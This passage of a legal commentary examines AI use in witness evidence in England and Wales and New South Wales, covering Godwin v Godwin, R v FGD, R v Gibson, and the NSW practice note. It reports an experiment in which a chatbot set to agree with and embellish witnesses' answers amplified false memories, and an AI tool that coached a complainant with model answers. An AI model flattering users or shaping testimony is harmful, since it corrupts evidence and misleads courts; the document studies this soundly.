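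In March, District Judge Bond had ordered the witnesses to follow PD 57AC. The order set out how to structure a statement and reproduced in full the confirmation that each witness had to sign. A statement that broke these requirements could be excluded or given less weight.

### What the witnesses said ChatGPT had done

Jason and Lucie Godwin disclosed in their statements that they had received "limited assistance" from a "digital assistant" with grammar, spelling and "presentation". The assistant was ChatGPT. They said that each had written a first draft and uploaded it, and that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged any words.

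This is hard to reconcile with the help they described. Correcting grammar usually involves replacing or moving a word, although correcting spelling does not, and "presentation" might mean headings and numbered paragraphs. Perhaps they meant that nothing important had changed. In any case, someone who pastes several pages into a chatbot and reads the result cannot be sure that every word is unchanged unless they compare the two versions.

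Judge Klein saw "no good reason" for either of them to have used ChatGPT. Both seemed sophisticated, and Jason gave presentations for a living, sometimes to large businesses. He had written his draft in Word, which has its own spelling and grammar checker. The judge also thought "digital assistant" an odd term for an AI tool in spoken English, and Jason could not satisfactorily explain why he had chosen it. The judge could not rule out that ChatGPT had contributed the phrase, or that Jason had been trying to obscure his use of AI. Nobody had given the court the first drafts.

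The missing drafts are by far the strongest of these reasons, because they could have settled the question. The odd phrase carries some weight, since a witness ought to be able to explain the words in their own statement. But technology companies have called products such as Siri digital assistants for years, and a salesman could easily have picked up the term. The lack of a good reason for using ChatGPT proves very little. Many capable people use it for proofreading because it is convenient, and having Word as an alternative does not make it more likely that ChatGPT altered their evidence.

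Judge Klein concluded that he could not be sure the statements were in the witnesses' own words. He did not find that ChatGPT had probably rewritten them. Civil courts usually decide disputed facts on the balance of probabilities, so "cannot be sure" sets a demanding standard for the witness. In practice, anyone who has used AI has to show what it did. Mishcon de Reya's *Godwin v Godwin* (2026) calls the judge's approach "somewhat draconian", given that the parties had no lawyers and nobody was really suggesting that ChatGPT had invented any facts.

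### How much ChatGPT mattered to the result

The use of ChatGPT probably mattered less than the attention to the case suggests. It only reinforced the judge's caution about Jason. He had already decided to treat both brothers' evidence cautiously because of two conversations that William secretly recorded. In the first, in July 2025, Jason told their frail and confused father that William meant to keep the whole estate and deceive social services about their father's means. In the second, in October, William frightened their father by suggesting that he might no longer be able to count on William's support. The judge also found that each brother had made claims with no foundation.

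The only reason Judge Klein gave for approaching Lucie Godwin's evidence cautiously was her use of ChatGPT, so if using it weakened anyone's evidence, it was probably hers. The judge did not accept her evidence, or Jason's, that Michael Godwin had repeatedly said he wanted to be buried in France, saying that nothing corroborated it. But he rejected William's account of the "waste of money" conversation on the same ground, and the judgment does not mention William using AI.

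Jason might well have lost even if the judge had believed him and Lucie completely. The judge found that their father had chosen Hargeville because he expected Ms Thomas to be buried nearby, which nobody could now say was likely. A burial there would have added about five weeks to the delay, and few people would ever have visited the grave. William wanted a cremation, but three documents showed that his father had consistently wished to be buried. The judge ordered a burial in England with a Church of England funeral, and put William in charge of the arrangements.

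The March order had warned that the court might exclude statements that did not comply. Judge Klein did not explain why he only treated these two statements with caution, but he had not found that they broke the rules, and both witnesses had come to court, where William could question them. But he gave no weight at all to a statement from Natalie Jones, a friend of William and his father. It lacked both a complete statement of truth and the required confirmation and, more seriously, she had stayed away from the hearing when nothing prevented her from coming.

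The judge was far more certain about another document, which did not involve AI. William relied on a letter to a French court that his father had signed in October 2025. William said in his witness statement that he had been "present" when it was prepared. In court he said he had typed it at his father's dictation and suggested perhaps three phrases. The judge was sure that William had composed the whole letter. It was complex, and its language resembled that of William's own court documents. The judge could also compare it with the recording made six days earlier, in which the father struggled to express himself and forgot what William had told him earlier in the same conversation. The judge had no such sample of the witnesses' own words for the ChatGPT statements, apart from what they said in court.

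### Could the witnesses have signed the declaration?

Nobody in *Godwin* would have had to sign the declaration that the Civil Justice Council proposed in February. But what would have happened if the court had put the same wording to Jason and Lucie themselves?

On their own account, they could have signed the declaration honestly. Checking spelling and grammar was an administrative use, and if the software changed no words, it rephrased nothing. "Presentation" is more doubtful, because the exemption covered formatting but not smoothing sentences. If ChatGPT had reworded a few passages without their noticing, they would have signed a false declaration in good faith. The test in the final report of October 2026 would have been even easier for them to meet. According to Legal Futures, the working group stressed that it was concerned with the result of using AI and not with the use itself,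 so a witness could presumably ignore changes that did not affect the substance.

The judge would probably have learned less from a declaration than from the witnesses' disclosure. A witness who had used AI only for exempt purposes could have signed the declaration without mentioning ChatGPT. Jason and Lucie volunteered that they had used it, so the judge could ask them about it. They had probably signed the PD 57AC confirmation that their statements were in their own words, since the judge criticised Ms Jones, but not them, for omitting it. If that confirmation did not satisfy him, a declaration about AI probably would not have either.

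Asking more questions does not always help either. In *M v F* [2026] EWFC 22 (B), a family case, a witness who had used AI to help prepare a statement faced detailed questions about how they had used it. According to a second-hand account by julia507, in *AI in the family courts*, the judge was still not entirely clear at the end. In Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements*, a barrister increasingly doubts that either people or software can reliably detect AI in a legal document, and asks whether courts can realistically identify forbidden uses without an admission, an audit trail or some obvious sign. In *Godwin*, the judge could not establish what had happened even with an admission.

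A declaration would have had some value before the trial. People who know they must sign one may hesitate to upload a draft, and standard wording would have avoided the argument about what a "digital assistant" was. A declaration might also have offset an unfortunate incentive in the judgment. Jason and Lucie were open about using ChatGPT and came under suspicion partly because of how they described it, so the next witness may decide to say nothing. If a declaration were compulsory, witnesses would have to lie to conceal a forbidden use, although they could still say nothing about exempt ones. If the aim is to inform the judge, a short account of which tool the witness used and what they asked it to do would be more useful than a denial.

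For now, many lawyers advise against using AI in witness statements. The law firm CMS thinks it is safest to keep it out altogether until there is further guidance. It reports that the Law Society, which agreed with the CJC's proposals for trial statements, suggested that court guidance could say the same in the meantime and define what "producing" a statement with AI means. Avoiding AI is sensible for anyone who can write a clear statement alone. Judge Klein's reasoning leaves some room for people who cannot, because he objected that these two witnesses had no good reason to use ChatGPT, and another witness might have one.

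### Experiments on memory and wording

*Godwin* was about whether ChatGPT had changed the text of two statements. AI might also change what the witness remembers. In *Gestmin*, Mr Justice Leggatt described the same danger arising from a solicitor's involvement.

The best-known experiment is by Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the five was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The second group answered in an online survey, and the third in a chat with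 a scripted "AI police chatbot".

The fourth group's chatbot used a language model, which the researchers had instructed to agree with each answer and reinforce it. If someone said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot told them that they were correct, added that the camera had probably captured the robbers' vehicle, and praised their attention to detail. Everyone then took the memory test, and took it again a week later. These are the average numbers of false memories, out of a possible five:

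| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Online survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 1.82 | 1.84 |

On the day of the experiment, the agreeable chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as no questioning, and 1.7 times as many as the survey. Both differences were statistically significant, and so was the smaller difference between the two chatbots. The scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more false memories than the survey, so talking to a machine does not seem to have been the problem in itself. The misleading questions caused some of the false memories, and the agreeable chatbot's encouragement caused more.

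People questioned by the agreeable chatbot were also about twice as confident in their false memories as people in the first group, and they were still more confident a week later. None of the methods significantly changed confidence in true memories, so the extra confidence applied only to errors, which is a problem for a court.

The headline figure of 36.4% is the share of the five possible false memories that people formed on average (1.82 out of 5), but Chan and colleagues in places describe it as the share of users whom the chatbot misled. The gap between the groups also narrowed. After a week, the first group had nearly twice as many false memories as before, though nobody had asked them the misleading questions, and users of the agreeable chatbot had 1.8 times as many as that group, down from more than three times. Trials usually take place months or years after the events, and a one-week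 follow-up cannot show how much of the difference would remain by then.

Polishing a statement differs from the interview in this experiment. Jason and Lucie said that they had written their accounts before they used ChatGPT, and nobody suggested that it had questioned them or fed them false details. In the experiment, the researchers planted the errors and told the chatbot to endorse them. That is much closer to a witness discussing the events with a chatbot before writing anything, particularly if the chatbot tends to agree with its user. The clearest lesson for lawyers is the familiar one that leading questions can create false memories. The survey doubled the number of false memories without any AI, and PD 57AC restricts leading questions for the same reason.

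An older experiment is closer to rewording. Chan and colleagues, who include the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus, describe a study by Loftus and Palmer in which people watched a video of a car accident and estimated the speed. Their estimates differed markedly depending on the verb in the question, such as "hit", "bumped" or "collided". A verb that software substitutes in a witness's statement might have a similar effect when the witness rereads it before trial. But the study tested words in questions, and a witness rereading their own account might notice a word they would not have used.

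For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people online to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others had an assistant that suggested text as they typed. The assistant was based on the language model GPT-3, and the researchers had set it up to favour one side. A separate group of 500 people judged the posts. The assistant shifted the opinions people expressed both in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

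This supports the worry that people can absorb a position from text they only partly wrote. But the participants were giving a view on a broad question, on which many people have no firm opinion. Whether Dad said he wanted to be buried in France is a question about an event, and someone who was there can check the words against their memory. The assistant also offered arguments while the participants were writing, whereas ChatGPT in *Godwin* received a finished draft.

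Both experiments also used models that are now out of date. A current model told to correct only the spelling is more likely to do just that than the models of 2022 or 2024 were, but one told to agree with a witness would presumably be at least as persuasive. A direct test of polishing would have people write down what they saw, give some of them an AI-edited version to approve, and question everyone months later. Neither experiment did this, so they give a reason to be careful with polished statements but don't measure the risk.

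### The value of keeping the first draft

Mishcon de Reya concludes from *Godwin* that a witness who uses AI should keep the original draft to show what the AI did. With both versions, a word processor can mark every difference in seconds. If ChatGPT did leave Jason's wording unchanged, his first draft would have been the easiest way to prove it.

Reed Smith warns that once AI has intervened, a court may be unable to separate cosmetic help from substantive influence. That is true if only the final version survives, but a judge who also has the draft can see which kind of help it was. The draft also records the witness's account before the software edited it. This matters if memory can change to match the text, as the experiments suggest, because a witness who has come to believe the polished version can no longer say reliably what they would have written without it.

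A first draft is not conclusive evidence, because the witness might have asked a chatbot to write that too, or created it only after the other side complained. The full chat is better evidence because it contains both the instruction and the reply, and "check my spelling" is a very different instruction from "make this more convincing". The witness should keep the first draft but not return to it repeatedly, because the Witness Evidence Working Group warned that numerous drafts may affect memory.

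Privilege would ordinarily have let Jason withhold his draft, but he could have chosen to produce it. An opponent might argue that a witness who uploads a draft to ChatGPT has lost the right to withhold it. CMS quotes a 2026 immigration decision in which the Upper Tribunal said that putting confidential documents into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain and waives legal privilege. The Tribunal was concerned with client confidentiality, and other courts may not apply its reasoning to a witness's own draft.

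Family lawyers have run into the same problem with social workers' records. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*, reported concerns that these tools were affecting the integrity of written documents. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) cites research by the law reform charity JUSTICE on social workers who use AI to record and transcribe their notes of meetings. The original audio is not kept, which may cause difficulties when a social worker gives evidence months later. The CJC's proposed declaration also would not have required anyone to keep the recording of a witness's interview, the solicitor's notes or the first draft.

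## Two criminal appeals: a witness who rehearsed with AI and a statement written by Copilot

The Civil Justice Council's proposals would not affect the criminal courts, which have their own Criminal Procedure Rules, written by a separate committee. But the criminal division of the Court of Appeal ruled on two cases involving AI and testimony in 2026. In June the case involved a rape complainant who had used an AI tool to practise for cross-examination, and in September a police officer who had used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement. Neither ruling settles how a civil court should treat a witness statement, but both are relevant here because the court could see part of the exchange between the person and the software, which Judge Klein could not see in *Godwin*.

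### Twenty-four questions with suggested answers

The Court of Appeal gave the June ruling in *R v FGD* (2026), [2026] EWCA Crim 918. The initials are random and hide the defendant's name. The trial took place at Lewes Crown Court before Recorder Hay, a part-time judge. The prosecution said that the complainant, who had taken alcohol and drugs, did not consent to sex and was in no state to consent. The defence was that there was no penetration or, if there was, that the complainant had consented. The complainant was the only prosecution witness.

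The AI documents came to light by accident. Defence counsel had challenged the complainant about where they were at a particular time that night. After court, the complainant went through their cloud storage and took screenshots to show their movements. When the prosecution asked to put these before the jury, the defence asked for a full download of the phone, and the recorder ordered one.

The download revealed two documents that summarised what the complainant remembered of the night and set out 24 questions a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers, under headings such as "On Consent and Capacity". The complainant said they had "put stuff into AI" to prepare for court. The text was warm and encouraging. It advised the complainant to have someone with them and promised a summary that would show "how strong and consistent your account actually is". The agreeable chatbot in the false-memory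 experiment by Chan and colleagues gave similar praise, although nobody has shown that the tool the complainant used suggested anything false.

The defence asked the recorder to stay (halt) the proceedings, arguing that a fair trial had become impossible. Its main argument was that cross-examination could not separate the complainant's own evidence from somebody else's. It did not accept that AI had written the documents, since a real person might have sent them. The recorder thought the documents were evidence of coaching either way, and he could not see what remedy was available. Prosecuting counsel appeared to concede the point, so the recorder stayed the case, and the prosecution appealed.

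### Familiarising a witness and coaching one

In England and Wales, witnesses may learn how a trial works but may not rehearse their evidence. Familiarisation covers things like the layout of the courtroom, the order of events and who asks the questions, and often involves a visit to the court. Coaching, also called witness training, deals with what the witness is going to say.

The leading case is *R v Momodou and Limani* (2005), which followed a major disturbance at an immigration centre run by Group 4. The prosecution relied largely on Group 4's custody officers, and the company's solicitors had arranged training for some of them before the trial. In a passage that the Court of Appeal quotes in *FGD*, Lord Justice Judge warned that witnesses who train together may bring their accounts into line. Even a witness who trains alone, with someone who knows nothing about the case, may sense which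 parts of their evidence are "not quite what is required". An honest witness may then shift the emphasis without realising it, he said, and a dishonest one will quickly work out how to improve the story.

The danger of one-to-one training applies readily to a chatbot, but collusion is mostly not a danger unless someone uploads another witness's statement. A witness who asks a chatbot what happens during cross-examination is presumably still only becoming familiar with the process. But the conversation can easily move on to the facts, and the chatbot, unlike a leaflet from the court, may offer model answers that the witness never asked for.

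According to Simmons & Simmons' *Court warns of witness coaching by AI*, the court was clear that coaching by software is still coaching. The judgment supports this, because it rules out coaching "by any means". However, Paul Jarvis KC, who argued the prosecution's appeal, did not dispute that the documents were forbidden coaching, so the judges heard no argument that they weren't. *Momodou* was about professionals who trained other people, whereas this complainant acted alone and may not have known that any rule existed. That is a good reason not to blame the complainant, but an argument that the rule therefore doesn't apply would probably fail, since the risk to the evidence is much the same.

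### Why the Court of Appeal reversed the stay

A judge may stay a prosecution only as a last resort, when the trial process cannot deal with the unfairness. Jarvis said the recorder could instead have given the defence more time, started again with a new jury, shown the jury the documents and let the defence question the complainant about them, or excluded the complainant's evidence. Defence counsel replied that excluding it would have ended the trial anyway, and that no jury could work out how much the suggested answers had influenced the real ones.

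The Court of Appeal could not tell which of these steps the recorder had considered. It reversed him mainly because AI could have affected only the complainant's answers in cross-examination, a point he did not appear to have considered. The complainant's evidence in chief was a recorded police interview, as is usual in such cases. On the information before the court, the complainant gave that interview soon after first going to the police, some years before the trial and long before using AI. There were also text messages to friends from the time.

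The court also pointed out that coaching usually happens in private, so nobody can discover exactly what the trainer said. In this case the jury could read everything that the AI "coach" had provided. The trial judge in *Momodou* had left the case to the jury while harshly criticising the training, and the Court of Appeal had approved, saying that juries "lean over backwards" to prevent the prosecution from benefiting from unfairness. The judges in *FGD* saw no reason why another jury could not do the same, and ordered a retrial.

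The point about the interview is strong, but it does not remove the defence's difficulty. The interview was free of AI, but nobody had tested it. Cross-examination was the defence's chance to do so, and the suggested answers covered exactly the questions it was likely to ask. A jury could still notice if the complainant's replies followed the script closely, so a fair trial was quite possible.

The record of the coaching was also less complete than the judgment implies. The judges accepted that they did not know what the complainant had typed, and asking for likely questions is very different from asking for the most convincing answers. The AI's introduction refers to checking in "again" and to "this section", which suggests that the two documents came from a longer conversation. The defence would have good reason to ask for the rest of that conversation before the retrial.

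Lady Justice May ended by warning that all witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare for giving evidence. (Legal Futures attributes part of this passage to "King LJ", but no judge of that name sat on the appeal.) In an extreme case, the court might have to consider excluding the evidence. Complainants in sexual cases who use AI to prepare also risk a more intrusive search of their online lives, and may put personal information into the public domain. The judges were uneasy that the recorder had ordered a download of the whole phone, even though this had produced highly relevant documents.

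### If the witness had been in a civil case

Bristows' *Witness coaching 2.0* calls the ruling the first appellate authority on AI-generated coaching in criminal proceedings and says it will probably matter in civil cases too. Peters & Peters' *Don't prompt the witness* takes the same view, because the court said that witness training "is forbidden in all jurisdictions". The court must have meant every kind of court in England and Wales, since American lawyers routinely rehearse their witnesses.

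A civil judge would often find it harder to repair the damage, because the reasoning in *FGD* depends heavily on an early recorded interview and few civil witnesses give one. Their written statements may come long after the events, and a witness could have been discussing the case with a chatbot throughout that time. Under PD 57AC the lawyer has to keep a record of the interview, but the witness may have started talking to the chatbot before then.

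The other side is also less likely to find out in a civil case. In *FGD* the defence saw the documents only because the complainant had produced screenshots and the recorder had then ordered the download. Civil parties do not ordinarily hand over a witness's phone. An opponent's best chance may be to ask the witness in court whether they used AI to prepare and, if they did, to ask the judge to order disclosure of the conversation.

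### The officer's instructions to Copilot

*R v Gibson* [2026] EWCA Crim 1302, decided on 22 September, concerned a victim personal statement that a police officer had used AI to write. Such a statement describes for the judge how the crime has affected the victim, and it can influence the sentence. Jerome Gibson had pleaded guilty to four offences, including causing grievous bodily harm and making threats with a blade, and received a sentence of 44 months. He sought permission to appeal against the sentence, partly on the ground that the prosecution had relied on the AI-written statement.

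In *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, the barristers Dolan and Hill (2026) report that the officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview and asked Copilot for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", concentrating on the knife offence. The officer quoted from the sentencing guideline and asked for the statement to meet its higher harm category. The officer also told Copilot that the goal was the highest sentence and a statement that would make "a judge or reader weep".

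The source material was genuine, but the officer chose the result first and then asked Copilot for a statement that would produce it. The Court of Appeal said that the statement read very much like rhetoric or advocacy, a fault close to the one the High Court found in the *Wetherspoon* statement. The sentencing judge had noticed this and relied on only two facts from the statement, that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim was afraid he meant to kill her. The victim had said both in her interview. The Court of Appeal was satisfied that Copilot had not invented them and that the statement had not increased the sentence, so this ground of appeal failed.

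As in *FGD*, the case survived because of an earlier interview. Without the transcript, the court would have struggled to tell whether the balaclava came from the victim or from Copilot. The officer's lack of subtlety probably helped too, because a judge can spot prose designed to make people weep but might well have accepted a plainer statement that slightly exaggerated the victim's fear.

The court called the officer's use of AI "deplorable". It said the police must never produce any witness statement "in this way", and that nobody should rely on such a statement in a criminal case. By then the police had removed the officer from frontline duties and were investigating the officer's conduct in this and other cases.

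It is unclear how much "in this way" covers. The court's words could be read to allow or to forbid an officer asking Copilot to put an interview into date order without adding emotion. Dolan and Hill think the court was condemning the officer's corruption of the evidence, and that AI was merely the means. They note that police officers routinely write statements for witnesses, sometimes from a telephone call, and that this is proper if the content is the witness's own uninfluenced account and the witness adopts it as true. Their reading is the more convincing one, because an officer who had written the same tear-jerking statement without software would have misled the court just as badly. Even so, a cautious officer will probably treat the ruling as a ban.

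### Would a declaration have helped?

A declaration like the one the CJC proposed in February would have covered *Gibson*, because Copilot had generated the content and, on the officer's instructions, strengthened it. But the officer would have needed to sign it. The victim might not have known how the officer had produced the text, so her signature would have given little assurance. The officer did know, and would have had to admit it or lie. In civil cases, the CJC wanted the declaration to come from the lawyer who helped to prepare the statement, whose position is much like the officer's.

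The declaration would not have revealed what happened in *FGD*. The complainant had given their evidence in chief in a recorded interview, and AI had no part in it. The same gap would exist in a civil trial. Suppose a witness signs a statement in March, and the solicitor truthfully declares that AI did not generate any of it. A week before the trial in June, the witness pastes the statement into a chatbot and asks for likely questions and good answers. The declaration is still true, but the witness's answers in court may be very different from what they would have been without the chatbot.

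A witness might instead rehearse with a chatbot before meeting the solicitor, then repeat its version from memory. The solicitor would write it down in good faith as the witness's own words. The February wording concerned the use of AI "for the purposes of generating" the statement, so it would probably not cover this either. In October the CJC added the word "influenced", which may go further, depending on how the rules define it.

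A warning would probably do more than a declaration to prevent witnesses from rehearsing with AI. The complainant in *FGD* explained what they had done when asked, and many witnesses would see nothing wrong in using a chatbot to practise for an ordeal. A solicitor or police officer could tell them early on that they may ask AI how a trial works but should not discuss their evidence with it.

### Responses from the police and the criminal rule-makers

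In *FGD*, the Court of Appeal mentioned the CJC's consultation and suggested that the National Police Chiefs' Council, the Crown Prosecution Service and the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee consider regulating AI in criminal cases. The court said the case was "unlikely to be an isolated example".

IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reported on 8 June that police forces in England and Wales had paused the use of AI in court statements because of concerns about accuracy. The pause does not look like a response to either ruling, because *FGD* was about a witness's use of AI and *Gibson* came more than three months after the report. In October, Thorne's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) described an instruction to forces to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including court statements. This may be the same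 pause or a later one.

Two reports about Derbyshire Constabulary are easy to confuse with *Gibson*. *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence* (Beschizza, 2026) relays a BBC story from June about a criminal investigation into a Derbyshire officer, thought to be the first of its kind in Britain. *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (TechSpot, 2026) covers the police watchdog's investigation of a senior Derbyshire officer for alleged gross misconduct. Both reports concern allegations, and there is no good reason to assume that either officer wrote the statement in *Gibson*.

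The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee met eight days after the ruling in *FGD*. Its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), contain no item on AI or the preparation of witnesses. The members almost certainly knew about the case, because Mr Justice Griffiths, who had sat on the appeal, attended the meeting, as did Jarvis and the police chiefs' representative. But eight days is little time to prepare a proposal, and the committee had further meetings planned for 24 July and 2 October.

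In mid-November, Dolan and Hill were still calling for guidance across the judiciary. They mention no new criminal rule or advice from prosecutors. They suggest changing the statement of truth so that signatories confirm that the statement is their own and that AI did not produce it. Alternatively, signatories could disclose that they used AI, as House of Lords committees now require of people who submit written evidence. Some coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths, have issued their own directions on AI-generated submissions.

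## New South Wales: a court that already requires the declaration

New South Wales already requires the confirmation that Dolan and Hill suggest for English criminal cases, and does so in civil as well as criminal cases. Since 3 February 2025, every witness statement and affidavit (a sworn or affirmed written statement) in the state's Supreme Court has had to state that generative AI did not generate its content. The requirement is in Practice Note SC Gen 23, the local equivalent of an English practice direction. Chief Justice Andrew Bell issued it on 21 November 2024 and, after a briefing for lawyers in December, issued an amended version on 28 January 2025. The NSW Government Gazette's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025) contains the full text.

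In its interim report of February 2026, the Civil Justice Council dated the note to "January of this year". The correct date is January 2025, or November 2024 for the first version. The working group probably wrote the passage during 2025 and forgot to update it. The mistake makes the rule look new, although it had been in force for a year and lawyers had already sent the Chief Justice their comments on it. The interim report does not discuss how the rule had worked. The group thought that a full review of foreign practice would not be the best use of its limited resources.

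### What the practice note covers

Bell defined generative AI as AI that can create new content, including text, images or sounds, from patterns in its training material. His examples include ChatGPT and several products for lawyers, and the note covers closed systems as well as public chatbots. The definition excludes software that only corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes, translates or helps with formatting, provided it does not generate substantive content. It also excludes legal research databases and ordinary search engines, unless the search engine produces an "apparently personalised textual answer", as Google now often does above its list of links.

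The exclusion's effect is unclear for someone like Jason Godwin, who said he had used ChatGPT only for grammar, spelling and presentation. ChatGPT is on Bell's list of generative AI programs, but the exclusion is for "technology or functionality", so a witness who used only its proofreading function could probably still make the required statement. The CJC made the same point a little more clearly by exempting administrative uses, whatever the program.

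The note bans the use of generative AI to generate the content of an affidavit, a witness statement or a character reference (a letter vouching for someone, such as a defendant awaiting sentence). It also bans using generative AI to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's written evidence. The document must declare that generative AI was not used in any of these ways.

The ban does not cover work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting, and Bell expressly allowed lawyers to use AI for chronologies and for summaries of documents and transcripts. This leaves a gap. If the solicitor in the warehouse fire example asked AI to summarise the supervisor's interview, the summary might read "told Dave, who acknowledged the warning". The solicitor could draft from it and argue that AI did only preparatory work, even though the summary left out the supervisor's doubt about whether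 Dave took the warning in.

The statement also covers any exhibit that the witness prepares for the case, such as a chart. In exceptional cases the court may permit the use of AI to prepare such an exhibit. The applicant must identify the program and its version, any privacy settings, the proposed use and the benefit. The statement does not have to cover exhibits that were not created for the proceedings. The same exemption in England and Wales would ease APIL's worry about witnesses who rely on old meeting summaries written by AI.

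Bell provided for permission to use AI only for exhibits, not for the text of a statement, and he did not mention accessibility software. A witness with dyslexia who depends on AI to form sentences would therefore have to ask a judge for an exception that the note does not provide for.

### What the CJC borrowed

The CJC clearly took much of its wording from Bell. The interim report has the same run of verbs, from "altering" to "rephrasing", and its definition of administrative uses follows his exclusions almost word for word, down to "otherwise does not generate substantive content". The working group summarised the practice note in its chapter on foreign practice but did not credit it for either passage. It also changed a good deal:

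| | New South Wales | CJC's interim proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the statement | The person giving the evidence | The lawyer who helped to prepare it |
| Documents | Affidavits, witness statements and character references | Trial witness statements prepared with a lawyer |
| Express ban on AI-generated evidence | Yes | No, only the declaration |
| Exhibits made for the case | Permission needed | Not covered |
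| Translation software | Exempt | Subject of separate questions |
| Accessibility software | Not mentioned | Exempt |
| Expert's use of AI | Permission needed first | Explanation in the report |

The most important difference is that the witness makes the declaration in New South Wales, while the Civil Justice Council proposes that the solicitor make it. Neither can vouch for what the other did with AI, so each version leaves a gap. Bell partly closed the gap in his version by also banning the use of AI to write the statement. A New South Wales solicitor who secretly rewrites a statement with AI breaches the practice note, even if the witness honestly declares that nobody used AI.

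The working group also thought that New South Wales would, or would appear to, require a statement about AI in pleadings, but the note has no such requirement. It does require an author who used AI in written submissions to confirm that the references are real, accurate and relevant.

### Experts must ask first

An expert in New South Wales needs the court's permission before using generative AI to draft or prepare any part of a report's content. The application must contain the same details as an application to use AI for an exhibit, and identify any documents the expert wants to give the program. An expert who gets permission must say in the report which parts AI helped to prepare and name the program and version. The expert must also attach a copy of any professional code that covers the use of AI and, unless the court waives this requirement, a record of the prompts and settings.

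Bell's examples of what an expert might want to do include analysing sound or video, searching very large data sets and running statistical analysis, so the rule covers much more than writing. An engineer who uses generative AI to sort ten million sensor readings would apparently need permission, even if the engineer writes every sentence of the report.

In professional negligence claims and some workplace injury claims, an expert may have to report before any judge has dealt with the case. In those claims, a party can ask at the first directions hearing for permission to rely on a report that AI helped to prepare. Alvarez & Marsal's *Integrating AI Into NSW Expert Reports* identifies the need for advance permission as a key difference from other courts' guidance. Asking first can settle an argument about method before a client has paid for the work, but it also requires a court application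 for uses that nobody would oppose.

### Chief Justice Bell's reasons, and his critics

Bell accepts that his court is more cautious than others in Australia, "if not all around the world". Neilson (2025) reported in *Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive GenAI rule* that he told the Australian Bar Association in August 2025 he was "unapologetic" about this. Hallucinations troubled him most. When a colleague asked a chatbot how people saw the Chief Justice, it answered "conservative" and quoted from an article that did not exist. Bell also feared that AI would encourage lazy research and that lawyers would lose essential skills. He conceded that better technology might address at least some of his concerns.

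These are mostly reasons to be careful with legal research, and don't explain why a witness should not use AI to tidy a paragraph. The note gives a simpler reason, that evidence should reflect "a person's own knowledge, not AI-generated content". Sir Geoffrey Vos, who chairs the CJC as Master of the Rolls, listed nine of Bell's concerns in a lecture in Sydney, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026). One of them, that chatbots tend to flatter their users, is directly relevant to witnesses, as the false-memory experiment by Chan and colleagues suggests.

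The Law Society of NSW's *Supreme Court AI guidance to safeguard justice* welcomed the note. Published Australian criticism seems to have focused more on the note's breadth than on the principle that evidence should be the witness's own. At the December 2024 briefing, Bell faced objections to covering closed systems, including those that law firms had paid to build. Neilson (2024) reports in *‘Not a substitute’* that he refused to exempt them.

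The objectors had a good point about confidentiality, and Bell addressed much of it in January. The Supreme Court of NSW's *AI Practice Note* (2025) explains that he split and revised the paragraph on restricted information after lawyers raised issues in writing and at the briefing. Lawyers may now put such information into a system that keeps it confidential, uses it only for that case and does not train on it. But a firm's own private system can still change evidence, turning "sort of nodded" into "nodded in acknowledgement" as easily as ChatGPT can.

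Another difficulty is that the rules differ between Australian courts. In *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model?* (2026), Williams, Roe and colleagues at the law firm Clayton Utz describe the New South Wales disclosure regime as the country's most prescriptive, and warn lawyers who appear in several jurisdictions to watch for the differences. These differences are more a nuisance than an objection of principle. The same paper advises that nobody in any court should use generative AI to draft, embellish, alter or rephrase a witness's evidence, which is very close to Bell's ban. A lawyer who follows that advice everywhere mainly has to remember to add the declaration in New South Wales.

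Vos made a broader case against caution. He called the argument from hallucinations "entirely flawed", because a lawyer who files false material deserves punishment whether the material came from a pupil, a judge's assistant or a machine. He said people should check what AI produces and be wary of "illogically holding AI to a different standard" from humans.

This is convincing for citations, which anyone can look up, but a witness's account is harder to check. Unless someone recorded the interview, the account can be compared mainly with the witness's memory, and reading a polished version may affect that memory. Vos's remark about different standards is harder to answer, because the practice note does not stop a solicitor from rewriting the evidence by hand.

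### Nearly two years with little to show

Six other New South Wales courts and tribunals have adopted the Supreme Court's rule, according to the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the Local Court of NSW's *Practice Note* (2026), the rule has covered all proceedings in that court since 12 January 2026. The legal publisher By Lawyers reports that two new court forms contain the required wording.

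Yet there is very little public evidence of what difference it has made. Bell cited the note in *May v Costaras*, which the state's Court of Appeal decided in August 2025. In a passage reproduced by Hearsay, he said that the note reflected the great care lawyers must take with generative AI, but the problem in that case was a litigant in person's use of AI in legal argument. Carter Newell's *The Chatbot Made Me Do It* describes a Personal Injury Commission decision about undisclosed AI and citations to cases that did not exist. Neither decision was about AI rewriting a witness's evidence. Commentators do not seem to have discussed any judgment on a false statement in an affidavit, or any application to use AI for an exhibit or an expert report. The court does not appear to have surveyed witnesses or lawyers.

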